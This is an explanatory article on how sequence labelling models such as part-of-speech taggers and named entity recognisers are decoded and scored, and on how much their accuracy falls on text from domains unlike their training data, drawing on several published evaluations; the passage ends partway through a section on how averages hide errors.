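# How accurate sequence labelling models are outside their training domain, and how to test them on the text they will meet

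## What sequence labelling models do and how they are scored

A sequence labelling model, or tagger, is a program trained on labelled text to assign one label to each token of new text. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or, in recent systems, a piece of a word. Part-of-speech taggers mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Named entity recognisers pick out people, organisations and places. De-identification tools look for personal data so that someone can remove it before a document leaves a hospital or a court. Other software uses the output of these models. Dukić (2025) mentions knowledge bases, news monitoring and virtual assistants in *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*.

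Developers usually train and test a tagger on text from one domain, meaning text that shares a source, genre, topic, period or style. Users then run it on whatever text they have, where it often makes more errors. Understanding why a published score may not reflect these extra errors requires knowing what the tagger outputs and how people count its mistakes.

Many items run over several tokens, so the labels have to record where each item starts and stops. Such a run of tokens is a span. In the BIOES scheme, B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end and S a span of a single token, while O (outside) marks everything else. With PER for person and LOC for location, a short sentence looks like this:

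| Maria | Lopez | met | Chen | in | New | York | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | E-PER | O | S-PER | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | E-LOC |

With N categories, the scheme has 4N + 1 labels. The widely used IOB2 scheme uses only B, I and O, so it has 2N + 1 labels and gives both "Maria" and "Chen" the label B-PER.

### From token scores to spans

The model computes a score for every label at each token. The simplest way to choose labels is to take the highest-scoring one for each token separately, but the resulting sequence may not be legal. Suppose B-PER scores 2.0 and S-PER 1.8 for "Maria", O scores 1.1 and E-PER 1.0 for "Lopez", and all other labels score far lower. This method would then choose B-PER and O, which starts a name without ending it.

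A decoder avoids this by scoring whole sequences of labels:

$$\text{score}(y_1,\dots,y_T)=a(y_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t(y_t)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}A(y_{t-1},y_t)+e(y_T)$$

Here $s_t(y_t)$ is the model's score for label $y_t$ at token $t$, $A$ is a score for each pair of neighbouring labels, and $a$ and $e$ are scores for starting and ending the text with a given label. Illegal pairs get a score of minus infinity. In the example, with all other terms at zero, B-PER followed by E-PER totals 3.0 and S-PER followed by O totals 2.9, so the decoder returns "Maria Lopez" as one name.

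Trying every sequence would be hopeless: 33 labels over eight tokens allow more than a trillion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by working from left to right and keeping, for each label $j$ at token $t$, only the best path that ends there:

$$V_t(j)=s_t(j)+\max_i\,[V_{t-1}(i)+A(i,j)]$$

At the last token, the Viterbi algorithm adds the end scores, picks the highest total and traces back the path that produced it. Decoding eight tokens this way takes fewer than 9,000 transition sums.

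The user can also adjust the transition scores. If the score for moving from B-PER to E-PER is reduced by 0.2, the totals become 2.8 and 2.9. The decoder then returns only "Maria" and leaves "Lopez" in the text, although the model itself hasn't changed. A setting that determines how readily the system marks text is called its operating point.

Decoding of this sort is old; what has changed is where the scores come from. In a hidden Markov model, as Scherrer, in *Sequence models*, sets it out, they are probabilities obtained by counting in the training data: how often each label goes with each word, and how often one label follows another. The tagger picks the label sequence with the largest product

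$$\prod_{i} P(x_i\mid y_i)\,P(y_i\mid y_{i-1}),$$

and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum like the one above. Conditional random fields, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), model the labels given the text and relax the strong independence assumptions of the hidden Markov model. Both kinds of model drew on features that people designed by hand. Recurrent neural networks learned their own features and led the field until about 2018, when pre-trained transformers arrived. The usual recipe since then has been to take an encoder, a network that has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and reads the context on both sides of a word, put a small classification layer on top, and fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled examples.

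In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, an openly downloadable model for finding personal data. It started as a generative language model with 1.5 billion parameters, 50 million of them active per token. Its developers replaced the word-predicting output layer with one that scores 33 labels (eight categories in four positions, plus O) and let each token attend to up to 128 neighbours on either side. A Viterbi decoder turns those scores into spans, using rules about which labels can follow each other and six adjustable biases. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that setting the biases to discourage long stretches of O and encourage new spans broadens redaction and finds more of the true items, while the opposite setting makes the detections more reliable.

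### Counting errors over tokens and over spans

Scoring compares the model's output with gold labels, the labels that the test treats as correct. The simplest score is token accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{tokens with the correct label}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

If a tagger misses 10 of the 20 one-word names in a 1,000-token text and makes no other errors, it labels 990 tokens correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, although it found only half the names. A program that labelled every token O (not part of a name) would reach 98%.

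Precision and recall leave the correct O labels out. Let TP (true positives) be the number of items that the tagger marks correctly, FP (false positives) the number of its detections that are wrong, and FN (false negatives) the number of true items that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

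The tagger with 99% accuracy has TP = 10, FP = 0 and FN = 10. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit a particular use. Scores that weight each error by how serious it is can correct for this.

Scorers can count tokens or spans, and the choice matters when items are longer than one word. Under strict span matching, a detection is correct only if its category and both its boundaries match the gold span. The decoder in the earlier example marked "Maria" but not "Lopez". If a token counts as found whenever it has the right category, token recall on this name is 50% and token precision is 100%. Span recall and precision are both zero, because the one wrong boundary produces both a false positive ("Maria") and a false negative ("Maria Lopez"). Some token scores also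 require the right B, I, E or S tag, so a reported token F1 needs a note on which rule the scorer used.

Dukić gives the example of a twelve-word sentence in which Paul McCartney performs in the United Kingdom with The Beatles. A hypothetical tagger labels "Paul McCartney" correctly, splits "United Kingdom" into a location and an organisation, and labels "Beatles" as a location. Ten of the twelve tokens have the correct label, an accuracy of 83%. Dukić counts four predicted spans and three gold ones, with only one exact match, so precision is 0.25, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.29. These are micro scores, which pool the counts from all categories. Macro scores average the scores of the individual categories. Here F1 is 1 for persons, 0 for locations and 0 for organisations, so macro F1 is 0.33. In a large test set, a model can fail completely on a rare category with little effect on its micro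 score.

Token and span scores can differ widely in published results too. On CredData, a collection of computer code with passwords and access keys left in it, OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.842 over tokens and 0.617 over spans for Privacy Filter. OpenAI attributes the difference to spans that the model partly detected but with different boundaries. On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual benchmark for personal data, the scores are 0.960 and 0.926. Which score is more useful depends on the task. Someone building a database of names needs exact spans. Strict matching penalises all boundary errors equally, but for someone hiding passwords, a span that runs one character too far does little harm, while one that stops four characters short may do a lot.

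Pre-trained models split words into pieces, while most gold labels belong to whole words. Dukić labels each word with the prediction for its first piece and ignores the other predictions. This convention is sensible for comparing models, but a redaction tool that works on pieces could still leave the end of a surname visible.

### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually label one corpus and split it into a training set, a smaller validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final evaluation. The standard split of CoNLL-2003, a widely used corpus for named entity recognition, has 14,041 training, 3,250 validation and 3,453 test sentences. If a corpus comes without a split, researchers make one at random. For EVEXTRA, a corpus of newspaper articles, Dukić assigned 70% of the sentences to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the test, and kept all sentences of an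 article in the same set. Otherwise, the test set would contain sentences about the same people and events as the training set.

Write $p_S(x,y)$ for the source distribution, from which both the training and the test examples come, with $x$ for the text and $y$ for its correct labels. Let $f$ be the tagger and $\ell$ a count of its errors, say the share of tokens it labels wrongly. The score on an in-domain test set of $n$ examples estimates the expected error on the source:

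$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;\approx\;R_S(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The user needs the same expectation under the deployment distribution $p_D$, the text the tagger will actually receive, in the proportions in which it arrives:

$$R_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

A larger test set brings the estimate closer to $R_S$ but does not reduce the difference between $R_S$ and $R_D$. The same is true of precision and recall, even though they are ratios of expected counts rather than averages of a loss, because each has one value under $p_S$ and another under $p_D$.

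The proportions of each kind of text in a test set matter as much as which kinds it includes. Suppose a tagger mislabels 2% of the tokens in news articles and 12% in chat messages. If four fifths of the tokens it receives come from chat and the rest from news, its expected error is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%, but a test with equal numbers of tokens from each would give about 7%.

Daumé and Marcu (2006), in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers*, call the assumption that training and test data share a distribution the most basic one in statistical learning theory, and observe that many applications break it. Much of the labelled text in the field came from news, above all from the *Wall Street Journal*, while the users they had in mind wanted to process biomedical papers, e-mail and transcripts of meetings. If source and target were identical, there would be nothing to adapt, and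 if they were unrelated, the source data would be useless. In practice they are neither. (Daumé and Marcu use "in-domain" for the target text. In an "in-domain test set" the word refers to the source of the training data.)

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and domain shift can enter through different factors.

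**Covariate shift** changes the inputs and leaves the correct labels for any given input alone:

$$p_S(x)\neq p_D(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_D(y\mid x)$$

When OpenAI gave Privacy Filter a web address broken over five lines, as can happen in e-mail, the model wrongly marked two of the fragments, "marissa" and "carter-1987", as people's names.

**Label shift** changes how often each label occurs, while the items of each category look the same as before:

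$$p_S(y)\neq p_D(y),\qquad p_S(x\mid y)=p_D(x\mid y)$$

For a tagger, $y$ is easiest to read here as the label of one token and $x$ as that token with its context. Suppose a tagger finds 90% of names and wrongly marks 0.5% of all other tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 20 names, it marks 18 names and about 5 other words, for a precision of 79%. If the same 20 names are spread over 10,000 tokens, it marks 18 names and about 50 other words. Precision falls to 27%, although the tagger's error rates on names and on other tokens have not changed.

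Label frequencies can differ widely between real corpora. Dukić uses two corpora for finding event triggers (the words that signal an event, such as "killed" or "battle"). Triggers appear in 93% of the training sentences in the corpus drawn from Wikipedia, but in only 22% of those in the other corpus, which is mostly news. Some of that difference probably comes from the annotators' instructions rather than the texts, since the Wikipedia corpus covers more than 150 types of event and the news corpus covers 33.

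**A change of labelling rules** alters the correct answer for the same text:

$$p_S(y\mid x)\neq p_D(y\mid x)$$

Whether the correct label for $x$ changes between domains depends on what $x$ stands for. Daumé and Marcu give the example of "monitor", which is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and most likely a noun in technical documentation. If $x$ is the word alone, its correct label has changed. If $x$ is the whole sentence, the correct tag for each sentence is unchanged, and the technical text just contains more sentences where "monitor" is a noun, which is covariate shift. Modern taggers read the whole sentence, so the second description fits them better, but a model that has learned to rely on the word itself will mistag those nouns under either description.

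In practice, labelling rules change because people want different things labelled. OpenAI's Privacy Filter defines its category for private dates as dates that identify a private person. In the sample e-mail in OpenAI's announcement, the model masks the date of a product launch. An office that reads the definition strictly would count that as a false positive, but one that wants every date in its correspondence hidden would count it as correct.

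SPY is a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations in which only information about the person asking the question counts as personal data. Privacy Filter also marks other people mentioned in the question, and under SPY's rules every such detection is an error. Before any fine-tuning on this data, its token precision was 0.414 and its recall was 0.795. OpenAI attributes the recall shortfall to a different cause, a change in the inputs, because the set contains unusual kinds of account number. The F1 of 0.545 combines precision and recall, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from failing to recognise personal data and how much came from a disagreement about whose names to hide.

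## How far accuracy falls on new text

A model's error on deployment text can be close to its error on the in-domain test set or several times larger. Part-of-speech taggers trained on newspaper articles lose two or three points of accuracy on a cleanly written fan wiki and about twelve on tweets. Models that label names have lost roughly 30 to 45 points of F1 on text from other sources, but some large pre-trained models lost nothing on news written 24 years after their training articles. The drop depends largely on how many unfamiliar words and names the text contains and how well the model labels them.

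### Part-of-speech taggers beyond the newspaper

Most work on part-of-speech tagging across domains is now old. The results below date from 2011 to 2023, and none come from a fine-tuned transformer. They are still good evidence on unfamiliar words, because a part-of-speech tagger has to label every word, so there is no dispute over which words count as items.

In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers*, Hansen and van der Goot (2023) trained two taggers on *Wall Street Journal* text from the 1980s: the Stanford tagger, which uses hand-designed features, and Bilty, a recurrent neural network. They tested both on 2,084 tokens from a fan wiki about the video game series *The Elder Scrolls*. The wiki is mostly well edited and reads like an encyclopaedia, but it is full of invented creatures, places and ingredients. The Stanford tagger's accuracy fell from 96.95% on held-out newspaper text to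 94.19% on the wiki, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 3.1% to 5.8%. Bilty's accuracy fell from 96.77% to 94.58%. Some of the errors on the wiki may be mistakes in the gold labels, since the two annotators agreed on 152 of 164 tokens in trial rounds and one of them then labelled the rest alone.

Accuracy fell much further on tweets. In the 2011 paper *#hardtoparse*, Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues ran SVMTool, a tagger supplied with a *Wall Street Journal* model, on 269 sentences from tweets. Accuracy was 96.3% on newspaper text and 84.1% on the tweets, so the error rate more than quadrupled. They also measured the effect on a parser, a program that uses the tags to work out the grammar of a sentence. The parser found the right head and grammatical relation for 88.0% of words in the newspaper text and 67.3% in the tweets. With correct tags, it reached 78.3% on the tweets, so tagging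 errors explain about 11 of the roughly 21 points it lost.

Accuracy still fell when developers were warned in advance that the domain would change. The organisers of a 2012 shared task asked participants to build a single parsing system that could handle changes of domain and noisy web text. Eleven sites submitted 20 systems. Petrov and McDonald report in *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* that even part-of-speech accuracies were just above 90%, and that the best parsing scores were in the low eighties, far below those on newswire.

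Behzad and Zeldes (2020), in *A Cross-Genre Ensemble Approach to Robust Reddit Part of Speech Tagging*, tested whether more training data would help. They trained the same recurrent tagger, Flair, on different corpora and tested each version on 2,966 tokens from Reddit. The version trained on OntoNotes, which has 2.4 million tokens of mostly edited print and spoken language, was 93.73% accurate. Training on a corpus of web text less than a tenth of that size gave 94.81%. Training on a mixture of seven kinds of web document, with only about 101,000 tokens and none from Reddit, gave 95.72%. The variety of the training text and its resemblance to the target text mattered more than its size. The OntoNotes version tagged 41% of sentences without a mistake and the mixture version 49%, so both made at least one error in more than half of the sentences.

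| Study | Training text | Target | Tagger | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and van der Goot | *Wall Street Journal* | Fan wiki | Stanford | 96.95% | 94.19% |
| Hansen and van der Goot | *Wall Street Journal* | Fan wiki | Bilty | 96.77% | 94.58% |
| Foster and colleagues | *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | SVMTool | 96.3% | 84.1% |
| Behzad and Zeldes | OntoNotes | Reddit | Flair | not reported | 93.73% |

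### What unseen words account for

Let $u$ be the share of test tokens that never occurred in the training data. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$A=(1-u)\,A_{\text{known}}+u\,A_{\text{unknown}}$$

On the newspaper test, the Stanford tagger was right on 97.14% of known tokens and 90.37% of unknown ones. On the wiki, the figures were 96.30% and 78.37%. Hansen and van der Goot give the unknown share as 12% on the wiki and as either 2% or 3% on the newspaper test. Their accuracies imply about 11.8% and 2.8%, which gives:

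$$\text{newspaper: } 0.972\times 97.14+0.028\times 90.37\approx 97.0$$

$$\text{wiki: } 0.882\times 96.30+0.118\times 78.37\approx 94.2$$

Three things changed between the two lines, and the formula can be used to estimate the effect of each. Raising the unknown share to 11.8% while keeping the newspaper accuracies lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. Reducing the accuracy on unknown tokens to its wiki value lowers it by another 1.4, and doing the same for known tokens lowers it by 0.7. These amounts shift if the accuracies are changed before the share, because each extra unknown word then lowers overall accuracy more. In either order, unknown words account for about 2 of the 2.8 points lost. On words it had seen in training, the tagger was nearly as accurate on the wiki as in the newspaper.

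The wiki sample is small, though. Unknown words make up 11.8% of it, or about 245 tokens. The Stanford tagger got 192 of these right, so its accuracy of 78.37% has a sampling error of around five points in either direction. Bilty scored 80.41% on the same tokens, only five more correct words, which is too small a difference to choose between the two taggers. The evidence that accuracy falls from newspaper to wiki is stronger for the Stanford tagger, which dropped 12 points, than for Bilty, which dropped about seven points from 87.84%.

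On tweets, familiar words suffered as well. The unknown share rose from 2.8% in the newspaper to 16.6%, and Foster and colleagues report that 53.2% of the mistagged words were unknown to SVMTool. With an overall error rate of 15.9%, that implies an accuracy on unknown words of

$$1-\frac{0.532\times 0.159}{0.166}\approx 49\%$$

and on known words of

$$1-\frac{0.468\times 0.159}{0.834}\approx 91\%.$$

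Accuracy on known words in the newspaper must have been at least 96.2%, which is what it would have been if the tagger had labelled all the unknown words (2.8% of the text) correctly. Its accuracy on known words therefore fell by at least five points on Twitter, where people use those words differently. For example, SVMTool labelled "Bed" in "Bed soon" as a past participle, and labelled the verb "heart" in "i heart beltran" as a noun.

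Anyone with the training data can count the share of unknown words in a new text without labelling it. Putting that share into the formula with the accuracies from the in-domain test will probably give too high an estimate. For the Stanford tagger on the wiki, this would have predicted 96.3%, when the true figure was 94.2%. The formula describes a loss well once someone has labelled the text, but before then it is mainly useful as a sign that a loss is likely.

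### Larger losses on names

Names vary more from one source to another than ordinary vocabulary does, and the recent results on them are worse. Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia (2025), in *Konooz*, collected and labelled about 777,000 tokens of Arabic in 16 varieties, from Modern Standard Arabic to Moroccan and Iraqi, with ten topics in each. They tested four existing models for finding names and similar items. Each model had learned from a different corpus or version of a corpus, and each had scored much better on its own test set:

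| Training data | F1 on its own test set | F1 across the ten Konooz topics | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojood, nested labels | 92 | 63 | 29 |
| Wojood, flat labels | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| OntoNotes (Arabic) | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| ANERCorp | 84 | 46 | 38 |

Nested labels allow one item inside another, such as a city inside the name of its university. The paper reports these falls as percentages, but they are differences in F1 points. The OntoNotes model lost the largest share of its starting score, about 46%.

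Dialect may explain part of the fall, since the training corpora consist mainly of Modern Standard Arabic, but it cannot explain all of it. On the part of Konooz written in Modern Standard Arabic, the better Wojood model scored only 73, 19 points below its score on its own test set. Across the varieties, Jarrar and colleagues report average falls of 25 to 30 points. The average fall for ANERCorp is probably larger than they report, because the 16 scores they list for it average about 50, not the 59 they print.

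The comparison may favour the two Wojood models, because a Wojood model produced the first labels on Konooz, which people then corrected. The other two models use different sets of labels, so the researchers had to map the Konooz categories onto them, and some of the fall in accuracy may come from differences in labelling rules. The OntoNotes model's F1 on percentages suggests this. It was only 0.08, although percentages are among the easiest things to recognise and the flat Wojood model reached 0.76 on them.

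Zheng, Li and colleagues found a still steeper fall in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (August 2026). They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained encoder, to find people, organisations and locations, using 1,014 sentences from documents that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. They tested it on about 300 sentences each from held-out filings, financial news and tweets about general topics, and averaged the results over three training runs.

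| Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 66.7 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Financial news | 39.1 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| Tweets | 35.2 | 18.4 | 24.1 |

The model found fewer than one name in five on tweets. The researchers chose these tweets as an extreme case, and they caution that the three test sets differ in topic, period, annotation process and density of names as well as in style. In the training filings, 66% of the names are people and 18% are organisations, while in the news test 24% are people and 47% are organisations. The tweets contain about two names each, compared with one per sentence in the filings. The researchers also kept only tweets whose names all fitted the three categories, which removed 2,179 of 2,807. When they included every tweet and ignored names outside those categories, F1 was 19.5, so the filter had not made the result look worse.

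Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen2.5, a generative language model that they trained to list the names in a sentence. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.2 on filings, 52.1 on news and 47.7 on tweets, so its score did not fall on news or tweets. These results come from a single training run, and the scorer gave Qwen credit for the right name and category wherever the name stood in the sentence, whereas BERT's answers had to match the exact span. Even so, a bank that compared the two models on filings would have picked BERT, which scored 24 points higher there, but would probably have been better off with Qwen on news.

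### Memorised names, context and capital letters

A model can recognise a name because the name appeared in its training data, or because the surrounding words indicate that a name of some kind must be there. In "the minister flew to Hammerfell", the words "flew to" suggest a place even to a reader who has never heard of Hammerfell. A model can score well on a test set full of names from its training data by recalling them, so the score is weak evidence of how well it uses context.

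Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, measured how varied names and their contexts are in different kinds of text. They concluded that unseen names are an important source of errors and are more common in more diverse genres. Taille, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) pointed out that the standard English test sets share many names with their training sets, so scores on them overstate the value of knowing the words themselves. They scored seen and unseen names separately, inside and outside the training domain. Contextual representations, which encode a word differently depending on its sentence, helped most with unseen names, especially outside the domain.

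The weighted average from part-of-speech tagging carries over to recall on names:

$$\text{recall}=(1-u)\,r_{\text{seen}}+u\,r_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $u$ is now the share of gold names that did not occur in the training data. Suppose a model finds 95% of seen names and 70% of unseen ones. If the benchmark has 30% unseen names, recall is 87.5%. If the text in use has 80%, recall is 75%, although the model is exactly as good at each kind of name as before. Precision does not split in the same way, because a false detection has no gold name to assign to one group or the other.

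The Arabic results suggest that coverage of names can matter more than similarity of language. Iraqi was the variety furthest from Modern Standard Arabic, as measured by a statistical distance between sentence representations, yet the nested Wojood model scored 67 on it, against an average of 64. Jarrar and colleagues checked the cases by hand and found that the two corpora share many names of people and places; phrases related to Iraq appear more than 700 times in Wojood. The ANERCorp model did best on Egyptian, and its training news covers Egypt heavily. The OntoNotes model did best on Lebanese, and its training data contains 2,099 mentions of names related to Lebanon. These are correlations over a handful of dialects, and nobody tested the effect by removing the Lebanese names and retraining the model.

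A cleaner test keeps the sentence and swaps the name. If a model finds "Jordan" in a sentence and then misses a rarer surname in the same place, the context cannot be to blame. Zheng and colleagues refer to earlier work with altered test sentences that pointed the same way: the models leaned on the names they had memorised. They saw something similar in their own tweets, where a generative model kept marking conspicuous capitalised words as people or organisations, in all five of the outputs they sampled from it. (This also means that a model's confidence can mislead.)

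Relying on memory is sometimes necessary. Agarwal and Nenkova (2023), in *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain*, give the example of a sports report in which Pollin clashes with Jordan at a bargaining session. From the sentence alone, either name could belong to a person, a place or a team. A reader who follows basketball can tell which, but a model can't determine this without similar knowledge.

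Spelling and capitals are a third source of evidence, and their use changes abruptly between domains. English writers capitalise proper nouns, so a tagger trained on a newspaper learns to treat a capital letter in mid-sentence as a strong sign of a name. Twitter users write "beltran" without a capital, put "ARROGANT" in capitals for emphasis, and copy headlines in which every word is capitalised. SVMTool labelled "ARROGANT" as a proper noun and missed "beltran". The problem is milder in the fan wiki, whose writers capitalise ordinary words such as "Strength" and "Endurance" when they are game attributes.

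The taggers did much better with the wiki's inconsistent capitals than with none. When Hansen and van der Goot converted both the training text and the wiki to lower case, the Stanford tagger's accuracy on the wiki fell from 94.19% to 89.40%, and its recall on proper nouns fell from 94% to 46%. Bilty's recall on proper nouns fell from 96% to 35%. Because these taggers had been trained on lower-case text, a model that has only seen normal capitalisation would probably do even worse on messages typed without capitals.

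Other conventions have no counterpart in edited text. In the Reddit posts, models from other genres labelled emoticons as punctuation and sometimes labelled words stretched out with repeated letters as proper nouns. People also drop the subject, as in "love when I see people". Behzad and Zeldes found that the taggers often tagged such verbs as bare infinitives or imperatives, because most verbs that opened a sentence in their training data were one or the other.

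### The CoNLL-2003 test with news from 2020

Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested models trained on names from 1996 on news from 2020. The better models did not fail, contrary to what the evidence above would suggest.

The test set of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters articles, nearly all from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020 and tokenised them with the original software. They selected articles at random until the new test set was almost the same size as the old one, with 46,587 tokens compared to 46,435. While labelling the new articles, they mixed in some from the old test set to check that they were following the old rules. Their labels on those articles scored an F1 of 95.46 against the original labels. They then trained more than 20 models on the old training data and scored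 each on both test sets, usually averaging five runs.

| Model | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF (recurrent) | 91.00 | 72.57 | −18.4 |
| Stanford NLP (conditional random field) | 88.28 | 76.58 | −11.7 |
| ELMo (recurrent, pre-trained) | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.3 |
| Flair (recurrent, pre-trained) | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.2 |
| BERT-large (transformer) | 91.77 | 89.93 | −1.8 |
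| T5-large (transformer) | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large (transformer) | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.6 |
| T5-3B (transformer) | 92.59 | 93.21 | +0.6 |
| LUKE (transformer) | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.0 |

Flair and RoBERTa-large differ by only a quarter of a point on the old test but by six points on the new one.

The falls could have two causes. Researchers had tuned models against the same test set for nearly 20 years, which may have inflated the scores, or the language and the names may have changed. Liu and Ritter found no sign that tuning was the cause. If the improvements had come from fitting the old test set, each point gained on it should have brought less than a point on the new one, but across models it brought 2.7 points on average. They also shuffled the original corpus into new training and test sets of the same sizes, and nearly all the models scored as well as before or better.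 They had the resources for only one reshuffle, though, and it may have been an easy one.

The remaining explanation is the passage of time, for which the evidence is strong for some models and thin for others. Liu and Ritter retrained ELMo's language model from scratch on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of news from roughly 2007 to 2011. Its F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.08 to 90.79, with almost no change on the 1996 articles. The labelled examples were the same, so the gain came from pre-training on recent text. They also continued RoBERTa's pre-training on news from a single year, once for each year from 2007 to 2019. Scores on the 2020 test tended to rise with the year, but only from 92.85 for 2007 to 93.25 for 2019, and repeated runs varied by about as much. RoBERTa's original pre-training had already included text up to 2019, and further training on old news could not undo that.

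Model size and the amount of labelled data mattered too. The smallest T5 model lost 2.6 points and the largest gained 0.6. With only a tenth of the labelled training data, Flair lost 7.8 points between the two tests, while the base version of RoBERTa stayed at about 88. Liu and Ritter conclude that good generalisation needs a modern transformer, many parameters, plenty of labelled examples and pre-training text from close to the period of use. This fits the account of memorised names, because the unlabelled text used in pre-training mentions many of the people and places of 2019, so a model may still recognise a name that is absent from the labelled data.

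This result is limited to new text of the same kind as the old. Both come from the same agency and the same days of the year, and both are in edited English, labelled under the same rules. Liu and Ritter controlled for these things, and they point out that in real use the data may come from types of text that did not exist when the benchmark appeared, such as tweets. Their finding shows that old labels do not necessarily make a model inaccurate. It gives very little evidence of how accurate a model will be on filings or tweets, or at a hospital that buys a tagger developed on news.

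Accuracy varies with the kind of article, even within one newspaper. Agarwal and Nenkova labelled sentences from the *New York Times* of 1987 to 2007, sorted by news desk. They fine-tuned BERT-large on 3,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a corpus of Reuters news, and tested it on each desk's articles. F1 was 91.4 on business and 89.7 on sports, both of which the Reuters corpus covers, but 64.8 on classified notices and obituaries. Those often open with a surname in capitals, then a dash and a first name, a pattern that is rare in ordinary news reports like those used for training.

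### How much of a gap comes from training elsewhere

A lower score on new text has two possible sources. The model may be unprepared for the text, or the text may be difficult for any model, including one trained on it. Only the first is a loss that different training data could recover. Write $F_{S\to T}$ for the score of a model trained on source $S$ and tested on target $T$. Then

$$F_{S\to S}-F_{S\to T}=\underbrace{(F_{S\to S}-F_{T\to T})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{(F_{T\to T}-F_{S\to T})}_{\text{loss from training elsewhere}}$$

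The extra quantity is $F_{T\to T}$, the score of a model trained on the target. Agarwal and Nenkova provide it for every desk of the newspaper. Their model for national news scored 96.2 on national news, and on four other desks its fall divides up like this:

| Test articles | National-news model | Model trained on that desk | Total fall | Difference in difficulty | Loss from training elsewhere |
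|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 93.9 | 96.9 | 2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| Arts | 88.7 | 92.1 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Classified | 83.6 | 94.7 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Sports | 77.9 | 94.8 | 18.3 | 1.4 | 16.9 |

Training on a different desk lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount on arts and foreign news, but the total fall on arts is three times as large, because even a model trained on arts articles scores only 92.1 on them, while one trained on foreign news scores 96.9 on foreign news. On sports and classifieds, almost the whole fall comes from training on a different desk. When Agarwal and Nenkova added ten sentences from each of the other eight desks to the national training set, F1 on classifieds rose from 83.6 to 90.2. F1 on sports rose by only two points, which makes sense if a model has to know the teams and players as well as the format.

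The reference model needs enough labelled text from the new domain, or it will make the loss look too small. On Reddit, a tagger trained on OntoNotes scored 93.73%, 2.2 points below the 95.89% of a tagger that Behzad and Zeldes trained on about 107,000 tokens from Reddit and seven other genres. Comparing the OntoNotes tagger only with one trained on 5,727 tokens of Reddit, which scored 93.53%, would have shown no loss. The loss may be greater than 2.2 points, since a larger Reddit sample might have raised the reference score further.

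Neither Jarrar and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report $F_{T\to T}$ alongside the falls they measure, so their comparisons do not show how much of the loss better training data would recover. Agreement between annotators is a rough substitute. Two people labelling the same Konooz text agreed with an F1 of 0.97, which suggests that the dialects are not too ambiguous to label, but does not show what a model could reach with a realistic amount of training data.

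The same gap in the evidence affects RoBERTa-large's improvement. It scored 0.6 points higher on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 articles. Unfamiliar news is unlikely to raise a model's score, so the 2020 articles may simply be easier. If a model trained on labelled news from 2020 would have scored 95 on them, RoBERTa-large would still be losing 1.7 points because of the age of its training data, and comparing its two test scores would not have revealed that loss.

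## Which items the errors fall on

An average score does not show which items a tagger gets wrong. Manning pointed out in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011) that part-of-speech taggers with about 97% accuracy on newspaper text label only 55–57% of sentences without a mistake. The 97% is easier to reach than it sounds because it includes full stops and words with only one possible tag. One wrong tag can still cause a parser to get the structure of the whole sentence wrong.

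Much of the difference between the two figures is arithmetic. The sentences in Manning's development set average about 24 tokens. If a tagger had a 97.28% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would label about 52% of 24-token sentences perfectly. Manning's best tagger, which had that token accuracy, managed 56.8%. Its errors were also concentrated on certain words: those absent from the training data made up 3.4% of the tokens but about 12% of the errors. (Some of the errors were not the tagger's fault. In a sample of 100, Manning put 15.5% down to wrong gold labels and 28% to inconsistent or missing guidance for the annotators.)

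### A fall that the average conceals

Overall recall $R$ is a weighted average over any groups of items, just as it was for seen and unseen names:

$$R=\sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

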